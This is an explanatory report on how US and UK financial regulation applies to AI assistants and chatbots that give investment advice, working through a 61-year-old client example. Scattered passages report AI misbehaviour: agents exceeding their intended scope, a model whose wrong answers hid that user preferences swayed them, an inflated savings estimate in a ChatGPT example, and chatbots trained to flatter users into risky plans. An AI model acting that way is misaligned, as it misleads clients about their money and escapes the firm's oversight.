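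Brokers' use of these models has since spread. FINRA's 2025 oversight report listed three uses, and the next year's report added a dozen more, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The additions include chatbots that answer questions and systems that tailor products or services to customers' preferences. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, described the AI agents that firms were beginning to explore. They include conversational agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and trade execution agents, which devise trading strategies and place the orders.

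FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of brokers have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that AI agents may go beyond their intended scope and that one invented fact may lead to further errors. Its suggested practices include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to systems for trading, payments or account changes.

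The last suggestion applies to the instruction "treat me as aggressive". An assistant that can rewrite a client's risk profile in effect has access to a system for changing her account. A broker that followed FINRA's suggestion strictly would let the assistant pass on the client's request and use a separate process to decide whether to update her profile. These are suggested practices rather than rules, so a firm could depart from them, but it would want a good reason.

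In July 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers that use predictive data analytics to eliminate certain conflicts of interest or neutralize their effect. Disclosing those conflicts would not have been enough. One objection was that the rule would treat almost any additional revenue as a conflict, even if investors also benefited. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but the existing duties would still cover an assistant that steered clients toward products that earned the firm more.

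Firms that breach these duties have no "GenAI made me do it" defence, as the law firm Debevoise puts it in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). Debevoise argues that a broker would probably violate Regulation Best Interest by relying on a generic prompt that omits the customer's risk tolerance, liquidity needs and objectives. It also says that a broker needs to know which facts led to a recommendation and which alternatives the tool considered. A model's own explanation may not be enough to establish this. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, most of GPT-5.2's wrong answers gave no sign that the user's preferences had influenced them.

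### When "information only" stops being true

Regulation Best Interest does not apply to the answers of a broker's assistant if the assistant only provides information and makes no recommendations. A broker may prefer to describe its assistant that way, but the description doesn't determine whether the regulation applies.

Suppose the 61-year-old asks her broker's assistant about two stock funds. The assistant is giving information if it replies that Fund A charges 0.1% a year and Fund B charges 0.6%, but "At your age, I'd go with Fund A" is much more likely to be a recommendation, even with "for information only" written underneath.

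A user tired of long comparisons might choose "direct" answers or type "just give me your pick". She has asked for a change of style, but the assistant may respond with a recommendation that the firm never intended it to make. A broker that wants to stay outside Regulation Best Interest should therefore test the assistant with each style setting and with blunt instructions. It may be more realistic to accept that the assistant will sometimes make recommendations and build the suitability checks it would need.

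### The firm and its model supplier

Most brokers will probably license a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own. The supplier may know far more than the broker about how the model behaves, but that does not transfer the broker's duty to the supplier.

| | The registered firm | The model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the client | Owes suitable advice, whoever built the model | Usually owes the client no adviser's duty merely for supplying the model |
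| Contract | Needs terms that let it meet its own duties | Owes the firm what the contract promises |
| Supervision | Tests the assistant, reviews its answers and can shut it down | Can provide test results and warn of changes |
| Records | Must be able to produce them for regulators | May store them on the firm's behalf |

The table describes a supplier that does not itself act as a broker or adviser. Debevoise notes that a company that designs or operates a tool to place trades for other people could count as a broker. A company that is paid to give investment advice through software may need to register as an adviser.

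The firm's contract with the model's supplier determines who ultimately pays for a failure. Suppose an update makes the model ignore clients' withdrawal dates, and the firm has to pay them $2 million in compensation. If the supplier had promised 30 days' notice of updates and gave none, the firm might recover some of that money, but it would still have to answer to the SEC or FINRA in the meantime. If the contract limited the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $200,000, the firm would bear at least $1.8 million of the loss.

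FINRA recommends that brokers' contracts with suppliers meet the brokers' regulatory obligations on generative AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Betterment's engineers and compliance staff worked for the same company, and its disclosures still fell behind its software for three years. A broker that licenses a model may not even know that it has changed. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally reduced its models' reasoning, and the reduction lasted until early February. A broker should therefore ask for advance notice of changes, the right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period, and prompt warnings of faults. If a small broker lacks the bargaining power to get these terms, it can rerun its own tests every week and switch the assistant off if the results change.

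Chatbot answers may count as correspondence or retail communications, which brokers must review and keep, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Investment advisers must also keep written communications about their recommendations, and the SEC found that Wealthfront hadn't always kept such messages when it sent them on Twitter. If a supplier deletes conversations after 30 days, the firm needs its own copy before then.

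Supervision is the hardest of these jobs to do well. Debevoise recommends that a qualified person evaluate AI-generated investment advice before the firm acts on it, but acknowledges that people may be too slow to do so while the trade is still worth making. That problem matters less for the 61-year-old, whose choice between 40% and 90% in stocks can wait a day. A firm could have people review every change of that size and a sample of the rest. They would need more than the 12 seconds that Fidelity's reviewers allegedly had for each options application.

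### A caution control that a firm could defend

The following design, inferred from the rules and cases, is one way a registered firm could let clients adjust an assistant's caution. No regulator has required or approved it, and a firm that followed it could still give bad advice.

The client can change the style of the assistant's answers, including their length, warmth and format, whenever she likes. She can also stop it from repeating reminders she has already seen, but she can't turn off the first explanation of a material risk. A setting that made the assistant argue for her plans would not count as a style setting.

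If the client asks the assistant to treat her as an aggressive investor, it keeps her earlier answers and asks what has changed. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question removed nearly all the unwanted movement in the advice. The firm updates her profile only after a separate check has compared the old and new answers, a step Robinhood's approval software lacked. The assistant should also ask about a request for less risk, since she may have made a mistake, but the firm should respect the lower limit while it waits for her reply.

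**Capacity sets a limit on recommendations.** However willing the client is to take risks, the assistant never recommends more than her finances can support. For someone living off her savings, a firm might begin with a simple formula:

Highest stock share = (savings − years to protect × yearly withdrawals) / (savings × assumed fall in stocks)

For the 61-year-old, protecting ten years of withdrawals against a 40% fall again gives a limit of about 42%. The assistant recommends that limit or the share she is willing to hold, whichever is lower, so choosing "aggressive" can't raise the recommendation above the limit.

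New facts can change the limit. Suppose she mentions a pension that will pay half her bills, so she needs only $10,000 a year from her savings. Protecting ten years of withdrawals would then take $100,000, and the formula would no longer limit her stock share. Her willingness to take risk would determine it instead, unless something else in her profile made 90% unwise. The assistant should ask for facts that would raise her limit as well as those that would lower it.

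The firm should log every change to a client's settings, including the old and new settings, the question put to the client, the client's reply, the model version and the first recommendation the change affected. Betterment's software ignored some clients' selections, so the log must also show what the assistant did after each change. Each week, the firm could change one setting on a dummy account and check that only the intended part of the advice changes.

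The limit applies only to what the assistant recommends. A client could still buy more stocks on her own where the law allows it, and a firm in the UK or Canada could follow the local procedure for clients who reject advice.

### What the control would cost

Asking the questions would probably cost firms less than they fear. Suppose a firm has 100,000 clients, and 8,000 of them change their risk setting in a year. If one change in ten needs an employee for 15 minutes, the reviews take 200 hours, or about five weeks of work for one person. The cost would be much higher if the automated check sent half the changes to staff. Clients would also lose patience, and some would presumably click through the question without reading it.

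The limit on recommendations is harder to get right, because it depends heavily on what the firm assumes.

| Assumed fall in stocks | Years of withdrawals protected | Highest stock share for the 61-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | about 56% |
| 40% | 9 | about 63% |
| 40% | 10 | about 42% |
| 40% | 11 | about 21% |
| 50% | 10 | about 33% |

Protecting one more year of withdrawals halves the limit. The formula is also as simplified as the earlier examples, so a firm that used it without a fuller model might keep clients out of portfolios that a good human adviser would recommend. The firm should treat the result as a reason to look more closely, and have an adviser who can approve a higher figure and write down why.

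Logging also reduces clients' privacy. A record of why a client's attitude to risk changed may mention a divorce, an illness or an inheritance. Regulators may need to see that record, but the firm's sales staff don't, and the model supplier doesn't need it to train its next model.

A firm could avoid much of this by offering no risk setting, but clients would still type "be more aggressive" into the chat, and the assistant would have to respond. A visible control with a question attached is easier to test than thousands of differently worded requests.

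Clients who understand the danger and want to speculate anyway are the worst affected, because a US broker's assistant couldn't help them choose what to buy. Some will give false answers to the assistant's questions, which makes the rest of its advice worse. Others will ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may help them choose.

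## General-purpose chatbots that can see a user's accounts

Since May 2026, some ChatGPT users in the US have been able to link their bank and investment accounts and ask questions about them without having to describe their finances. The 61-year-old could link the account holding her $240,000 and ask whether to put 90% of it in stocks. A robo-adviser that answered would owe her a fiduciary duty, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would.

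### What ChatGPT can read

ChatGPT users connect their accounts through Plaid, which passes financial data between banks and apps, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). They can link accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI first offered the feature to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan, extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in June, and wants to offer it to everyone eventually.

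ChatGPT can read the balances, transactions, investments and liabilities in a user's connected accounts. It can't see full account numbers or change the accounts. Users can add facts that a bank statement wouldn't show, such as a loan from their parents, and ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations.

Account access could give ChatGPT a fuller client profile than many robo-advisers' questionnaires do. The data might show that the 61-year-old has $240,000, little debt and bills of $3,500 a month. But account data mostly describe the past. They would not show that she plans to withdraw $20,000 a year from age 64, so she would have to mention it. They could also easily leave out a pension or an account she hadn't linked.

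She could also switch off most of this profile without meaning to, by using a temporary chat for privacy. ChatGPT doesn't use connected accounts in these chats, which don't appear in a user's history. If she asked about the 90% portfolio in one, the answer would not take her balances into account unless she typed them in.

### What it says about a user's money

OpenAI illustrates the feature with a user who wants to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT offers general tips, such as cutting takeout from five times a week to two. With linked accounts, it reviews the user's spending from February 1 to May 9 and proposes limits for every category except subscriptions, where it suggests cancelling one or two. It estimates that the user could save about $705 a month.

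That estimate does not match the spending figures in the same answer. The table shows those figures as monthly averages alongside the proposed limits.

| Category | Average monthly spending | Proposed monthly limit | Saving if the user keeps to the limit | Saving ChatGPT estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | about $500 | $450 | about $50 | $200 |
| Shopping | about $390 | $300 | about $90 | $200 |
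| Transport | about $450 | $400 | about $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | about $670 | about $540–650 | about $15–125 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | about $130 | none given | $30, if ChatGPT is right | $30 |

Together, the limits and the cancelled subscriptions would save roughly $235 to $345 a month, at most half of what ChatGPT estimates. ChatGPT also advises moving $500 a month into savings automatically, so the user would have to find at least $155 a month elsewhere. ChatGPT's estimate might be closer if spending had risen sharply toward the end of the period, but the answer doesn't mention such a rise.

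This is one example from a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate the feature. The default model at launch, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own benchmark, and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. Those scores combine accuracy with the general quality of the answers. OpenAI has released better models since.

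A flawed budget would not breach a suitability rule, because it doesn't recommend an investment. But it shows why account data alone can't make advice reliable. A plan built on the user's real transactions looks precise, and few people would check the arithmetic.

OpenAI includes a disclaimer that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice", but says in the same announcement that linking accounts makes ChatGPT's guidance "more personal and complete". Both statements can be true, but the second could weaken OpenAI's position if it ever had to argue that ChatGPT offers only general information.

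### Does OpenAI fit the definition of an investment adviser?

The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A company counts as an adviser only if it meets every part of that definition. In 1987, SEC staff explained how they read each part in a release written mainly for financial planners and pension consultants who gave investment advice alongside other services.

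Compensation is the easiest part to establish. The staff count any economic benefit as compensation, and the client need not pay a separate fee for the advice. Plus subscribers in the US pay $20 a month. OpenAI could say that this fee pays for help with many other tasks, but the staff's reading also covers a fee for a bundle of services. If OpenAI made the account link free, compensation would be harder to establish, although payments from business partners might count. OpenAI wants users to be able to apply for a recommended credit card through Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. If Intuit paid for those referrals, OpenAI would be earning money from its recommendations.

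Giving advice doesn't have to be the company's main business. The staff ask whether it presents itself as an investment adviser, charges separately for the advice, or gives specific advice about securities on more than rare and isolated occasions. OpenAI's disclaimer helps it with the first test, and the bundled subscription helps with the second. The third is more of a problem because of ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask it about budgets, investments and other money matters. If 1% of them received specific advice about securities, that would be more than 2 million people a month.

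The advice must also concern securities, which rules out the savings plan. Telling the 61-year-old to sell one stock fund and buy another would clearly qualify. On the staff's reading, telling her what percentage of her money to put in particular types of fund would also qualify, even if no fund were named. Explaining what a bond fund is would not qualify.

Under OpenAI's behaviour policy, its models should not give definitive advice by default. If ChatGPT always followed that policy, OpenAI would have a much stronger argument that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice. Outsiders can't easily tell how often ChatGPT departs from the policy, especially with users who have asked for direct answers.

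If OpenAI met the definition, it would owe a fiduciary duty whether or not it had registered with the SEC, and its disclaimer could not waive that duty. The Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is solely incidental to their profession, but that list doesn't mention software companies. OpenAI would probably have to rely on the exclusion for publishers.

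### *Lowe v. SEC* and the exclusion for publishers

The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters for thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

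The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personal investment advice. Lowe's newsletters gave all subscribers the same commentary, and the SEC had not shown that he was using them to promote shares he had an interest in. He counted as a publisher as long as his communications with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal".

ChatGPT's answer to the 61-year-old is much less like a newsletter. It would draw on her balances, her holdings and perhaps her financial memories. No other user would receive it, so it would have no general circulation in any ordinary sense.

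A user could also get a personalized answer from ChatGPT by typing in her age, her savings and the date she needs the money. Linking accounts matters because it makes personalization the purpose of the feature. OpenAI could argue that its model is more like a reference book that each reader consults differently. That comparison suits a question about what an index fund is, but it is a poor fit for "What should I do with my retirement account?"

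Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, would have decided the case on different grounds. He considered Lowe an investment adviser but thought that banning his newsletters would violate the First Amendment. White thought the government had more power to license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs. A chatbot that reviews a user's accounts before recommending a portfolio comes close to that description, though a court would have to decide whether software exercises judgment on anyone's behalf.

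Later cases offer some support to both sides. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a case against an online stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who said he was only a publisher. The SEC alleged that he had advised subscribers individually by email and in a chat room. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal court in Washington held that the government could not require publishers of commodity-trading newsletters and software to register as advisers. Those publishers gave customers no personal advice, so the decision would help OpenAI defend answers to general questions more than answers that draw on a user's linked accounts.

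In a 2006 settlement, the SEC also treated the newsletter publisher Weiss Research as an adviser because it had arranged for brokers to carry out its recommendations automatically in subscribers' accounts. The settlement would become more relevant if ChatGPT could trade in the accounts it reads.

### Should the Advisers Act apply?

The case for coverage rests on consistency. A robo-adviser that asks five questions and recommends a portfolio owes its client a fiduciary duty. It would be odd if ChatGPT could read every transaction in her account and recommend the same portfolio for a monthly fee, yet OpenAI owed her no such duty because the chatbot also answers questions on other subjects. Registered firms would also have reason to complain, since they pay for supervision, records and suitability checks while a rival avoids those costs.

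There are also good reasons to hesitate before imposing full adviser duties on chatbot companies. Many people who ask ChatGPT about money would never hire an adviser, and a company facing those duties might block investment questions. Someone with $3,000 who doesn't know what a fund fee is would then lose a useful explanation. The Act also assumes that a firm knows when it has taken on a client. A chatbot may answer one question about a stock during a long conversation about something else, and it is hard to say what OpenAI should have asked the user beforehand.

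The second argument is much weaker for someone who has linked her accounts, because linking them is very much like becoming a client. OpenAI probably meets the definition if ChatGPT then recommends specific funds to her for a subscription fee, but probably doesn't if ChatGPT only charts her spending and explains her options.

No US court or regulator appears to have settled the matter. The SEC's Brian Daly described it as open in February 2026, and by early December no one had published an answer to the questions from Democrats in Congress.

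### The UK regulator's position

OpenAI launched the account link only in the US, so the UK debate has been about general-purpose chatbots more broadly. The FCA says these chatbots are unregulated but that tools specifically set up to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. The reason, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA finds young investors put their trust in AI*, is that general-purpose tools respond to many kinds of prompts and "aren't set up" to help with financial advice.

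The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior official at the regulator, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, reports that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while about 9% use a traditional adviser.

UK law regulates activities, whatever technology a company uses. Mills considered this approach broadly sound but expected it to work less well when AI recommends and the user decides, because personal recommendations from an unregulated chatbot may closely resemble regulated advice. He also saw a risk to competition. Under a new UK regime called targeted support, a regulated firm may suggest investments to a group of customers with similar characteristics, such as people holding too much cash, whereas an unregulated chatbot can already tailor its suggestions to one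 person.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the use of general-purpose chatbots for personal finance within three to six months, a period that ends in early January 2027. The review would examine how the legal tests apply to conversations, including whether a chatbot's provider gives advice "by way of business". The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory boundary, or leave the boundary as it is. Mills also suggested that the FCA consider seeking more powers.

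The FCA responded on October 19 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes Rusu as acknowledging that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". She asked providers of general-purpose tools to use clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline.

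Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not push for new AI legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). In November, the regulator published its expectations for AI agents in financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

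### Has the boundary already been crossed?

Some lawyers think the FCA doesn't need new legislation because chatbots may already be breaking the law. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) argues that the regulator's position "deserves serious scrutiny" but accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

The wording of UK law partly supports this view. A company generally needs FCA authorisation if it advises investors, by way of business, on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most authorised firms have legally counted as doing this only when they make a personal recommendation. The older, wider definition still applies to companies without authorisation, so in this respect the law is stricter for OpenAI than for a UK stockbroker.

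However, the words "particular investment" limit the UK definition, so it would probably exclude some answers that could count as investment advice in the US.

| What a chatbot might tell the 61-year-old | Advice about securities in the US? | Advice on a particular investment in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep dining under $450 a month." | No | No |
| "Hold 40% in stock funds and 60% in bond funds." | Probably, on the SEC staff's 1987 reading | Probably not |
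| "Sell Fund B and buy Fund A." | Yes | Yes |

The FCA can point out that UK law also exempts newspapers and information services if giving investment advice isn't their principal purpose. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't clearly qualify for that exemption, which Parliament wrote for publications, but the exemption shows that purpose can matter. There may also be a dispute about whether an American company with no UK adviser business is giving advice "by way of business" in the UK.

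The regulator's reasoning would be much less convincing for a product like ChatGPT's account link. OpenAI built a separate finance section, tested it with finance professionals and encourages users to connect their investment accounts. If OpenAI launched the same product in the UK, it could hardly claim that the product wasn't set up to help people with their finances. The FCA would have to decide whether "financial advice" in its statement covers tools that analyse a user's portfolio without calling the result advice.

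### What young investors believe

Many users assume they are already protected. On July 24, 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. The ombudsman resolves complaints against regulated firms, while the compensation scheme pays customers of regulated firms that have failed.

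Of the investors surveyed, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI. Yet 73% accepted that AI can be inaccurate and 86% saw the need to check its sources, International Adviser reports. Investors can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still assume that a regulator would help if a mistake cost them money.

The 44% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if the sample had been random. The survey covered younger people interested in investing, so it provides no evidence about 61-year-olds. However, a larger survey of 5,026 financial services customers in April found a similar gap. Only 40% correctly said they would have no formal route to redress over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, according to EconoTimes.

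Disclaimers could correct this belief if they addressed it directly. A regulated service could also call itself "not a replacement for professional financial advice," so users can't infer from that phrase that the chatbot is unregulated. A more useful disclaimer would be "No financial regulator supervises this answer, and you can't take a complaint about it to the ombudsman." Even a user who has told the chatbot to skip disclaimers would need to see it at least once, perhaps when she links her accounts.

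### What a user can do if advice law doesn't apply

Suppose ChatGPT tells the 61-year-old that 90% in stocks would suit her. She buys the funds herself, stocks fall 40%, and she loses $86,400. If OpenAI owed her no adviser's duty, she would have to rely on general law, which protects her much better against false statements than against poorly judged advice.

She could begin with consumer protection law. US states let consumers sue over deceptive business practices, and federal agencies can also act against those practices. The federal law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also covers some financial advice on "individual financial matters", which might include an analysis of her linked accounts, but she could not sue under that law herself. These laws would help if OpenAI had falsely advertised that ChatGPT checks every linked account, but would be less useful if the company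 had described the product accurately and ChatGPT had given bad advice.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty by contract. A paying subscriber could try to show that an answer fell below that standard, although courts would first have to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot. According to Mills, consumer law may sometimes provide redress outside the FCA's remit. However, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found in a 2025 paper that consumer law may need reform to deal with AI.

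A negligence claim would face an earlier obstacle, because courts in both countries are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant or took responsibility for the advice. The leading British case, *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), established that a careless statement can create liability, but the claimant lost because the bank had said it gave the statement "without responsibility". OpenAI would presumably rely on its own disclaimer in the same way, although modern UK law lets a court reject a disclaimer that is unfair to a consumer.

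A misrepresentation claim is more promising if ChatGPT got a fact wrong. If it told her that a fund charged 0.1% a year when the real fee was 0.6%, the difference on $216,000 would cost her $1,080 a year, and she could prove the error from the fund's own documents. Her $86,400 market loss is much harder to recover this way, because "90% in stocks would suit you" is an opinion and the misstated fee didn't cause the crash.

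Liability for a chatbot's wrong answer depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the customer had asked a company about its own prices and had good reason to trust the answer.

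OpenAI won the other case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. An investor who lost money by relying on a false answer would have a better case on that point, but OpenAI would still cite its warnings.

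The contract may matter more than any of these theories. In its US terms of use dated December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, required individual arbitration for most disputes, and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For a Plus subscriber, that would be $240, or about 0.3% of the 61-year-old's loss. Some states' laws restrict such limits, and terms for users in other countries can differ. She would also need evidence, so it would help to keep a copy of the conversation before deleting it from her history.

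Establishing that OpenAI is an investment adviser would not fully solve this problem. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but can't sue under the Act for their investment losses. She might get her subscription fees back this way, but she would have to seek the $86,400 under state law, where it would help to show that OpenAI had been her fiduciary. The main benefit of coverage under the Act would be that the SEC could examine and penalize the company, perhaps before she lost anything.

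### Treating conversational agents as fiduciaries

A 2026 proposal would treat conversational agents as fiduciaries. In a related proposal, Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should owe duties to the users who trust them with personal data. He called such companies "information fiduciaries". A chatbot's fiduciary duty would have to fall on the company behind it, since software can't pay compensation.

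A duty of loyalty is the more practical half of the idea. OpenAI would have to recommend the credit card that was better for the user, even if another card paid OpenAI a referral fee. A company can follow that rule without knowing much about the user, and the rule makes as much sense for insurance questions as for stock questions. The duty would also forbid a company from training a chatbot to flatter users by agreeing with their risky plans so that they renew their subscriptions.

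Critics of Balkin's idea, notably the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen, argued in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. This objection is serious for businesses that depend on advertising but weaker for subscription services. Investment advisers also have shareholders, yet they owe duties to their clients.

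The main difficulty is deciding how much care the company would owe. A human adviser agrees with her client on what she will do, and that agreement determines what she has to find out. A general-purpose chatbot has no such agreement limiting its role. It may help the 61-year-old with a birthday speech, then her taxes, then her retirement savings. If OpenAI owed her full fiduciary care throughout, ChatGPT might have to ask about her debts and health before explaining what a bond is. Courts could instead apply that duty only when an answer became a recommendation, but they would then have to make the same distinction the Advisers Act already makes.

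A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems by applying the duty of care only when a user links her accounts and asks what to do with the money in them. Before recommending a portfolio, ChatGPT would then have to ask when she needs the money, even if she had told it to stop asking questions. It could still explain bonds to anyone without asking about their finances. But the rule would not cover users who type in their balances, and a company could avoid the duty by inviting users to upload statements instead of linking accounts.
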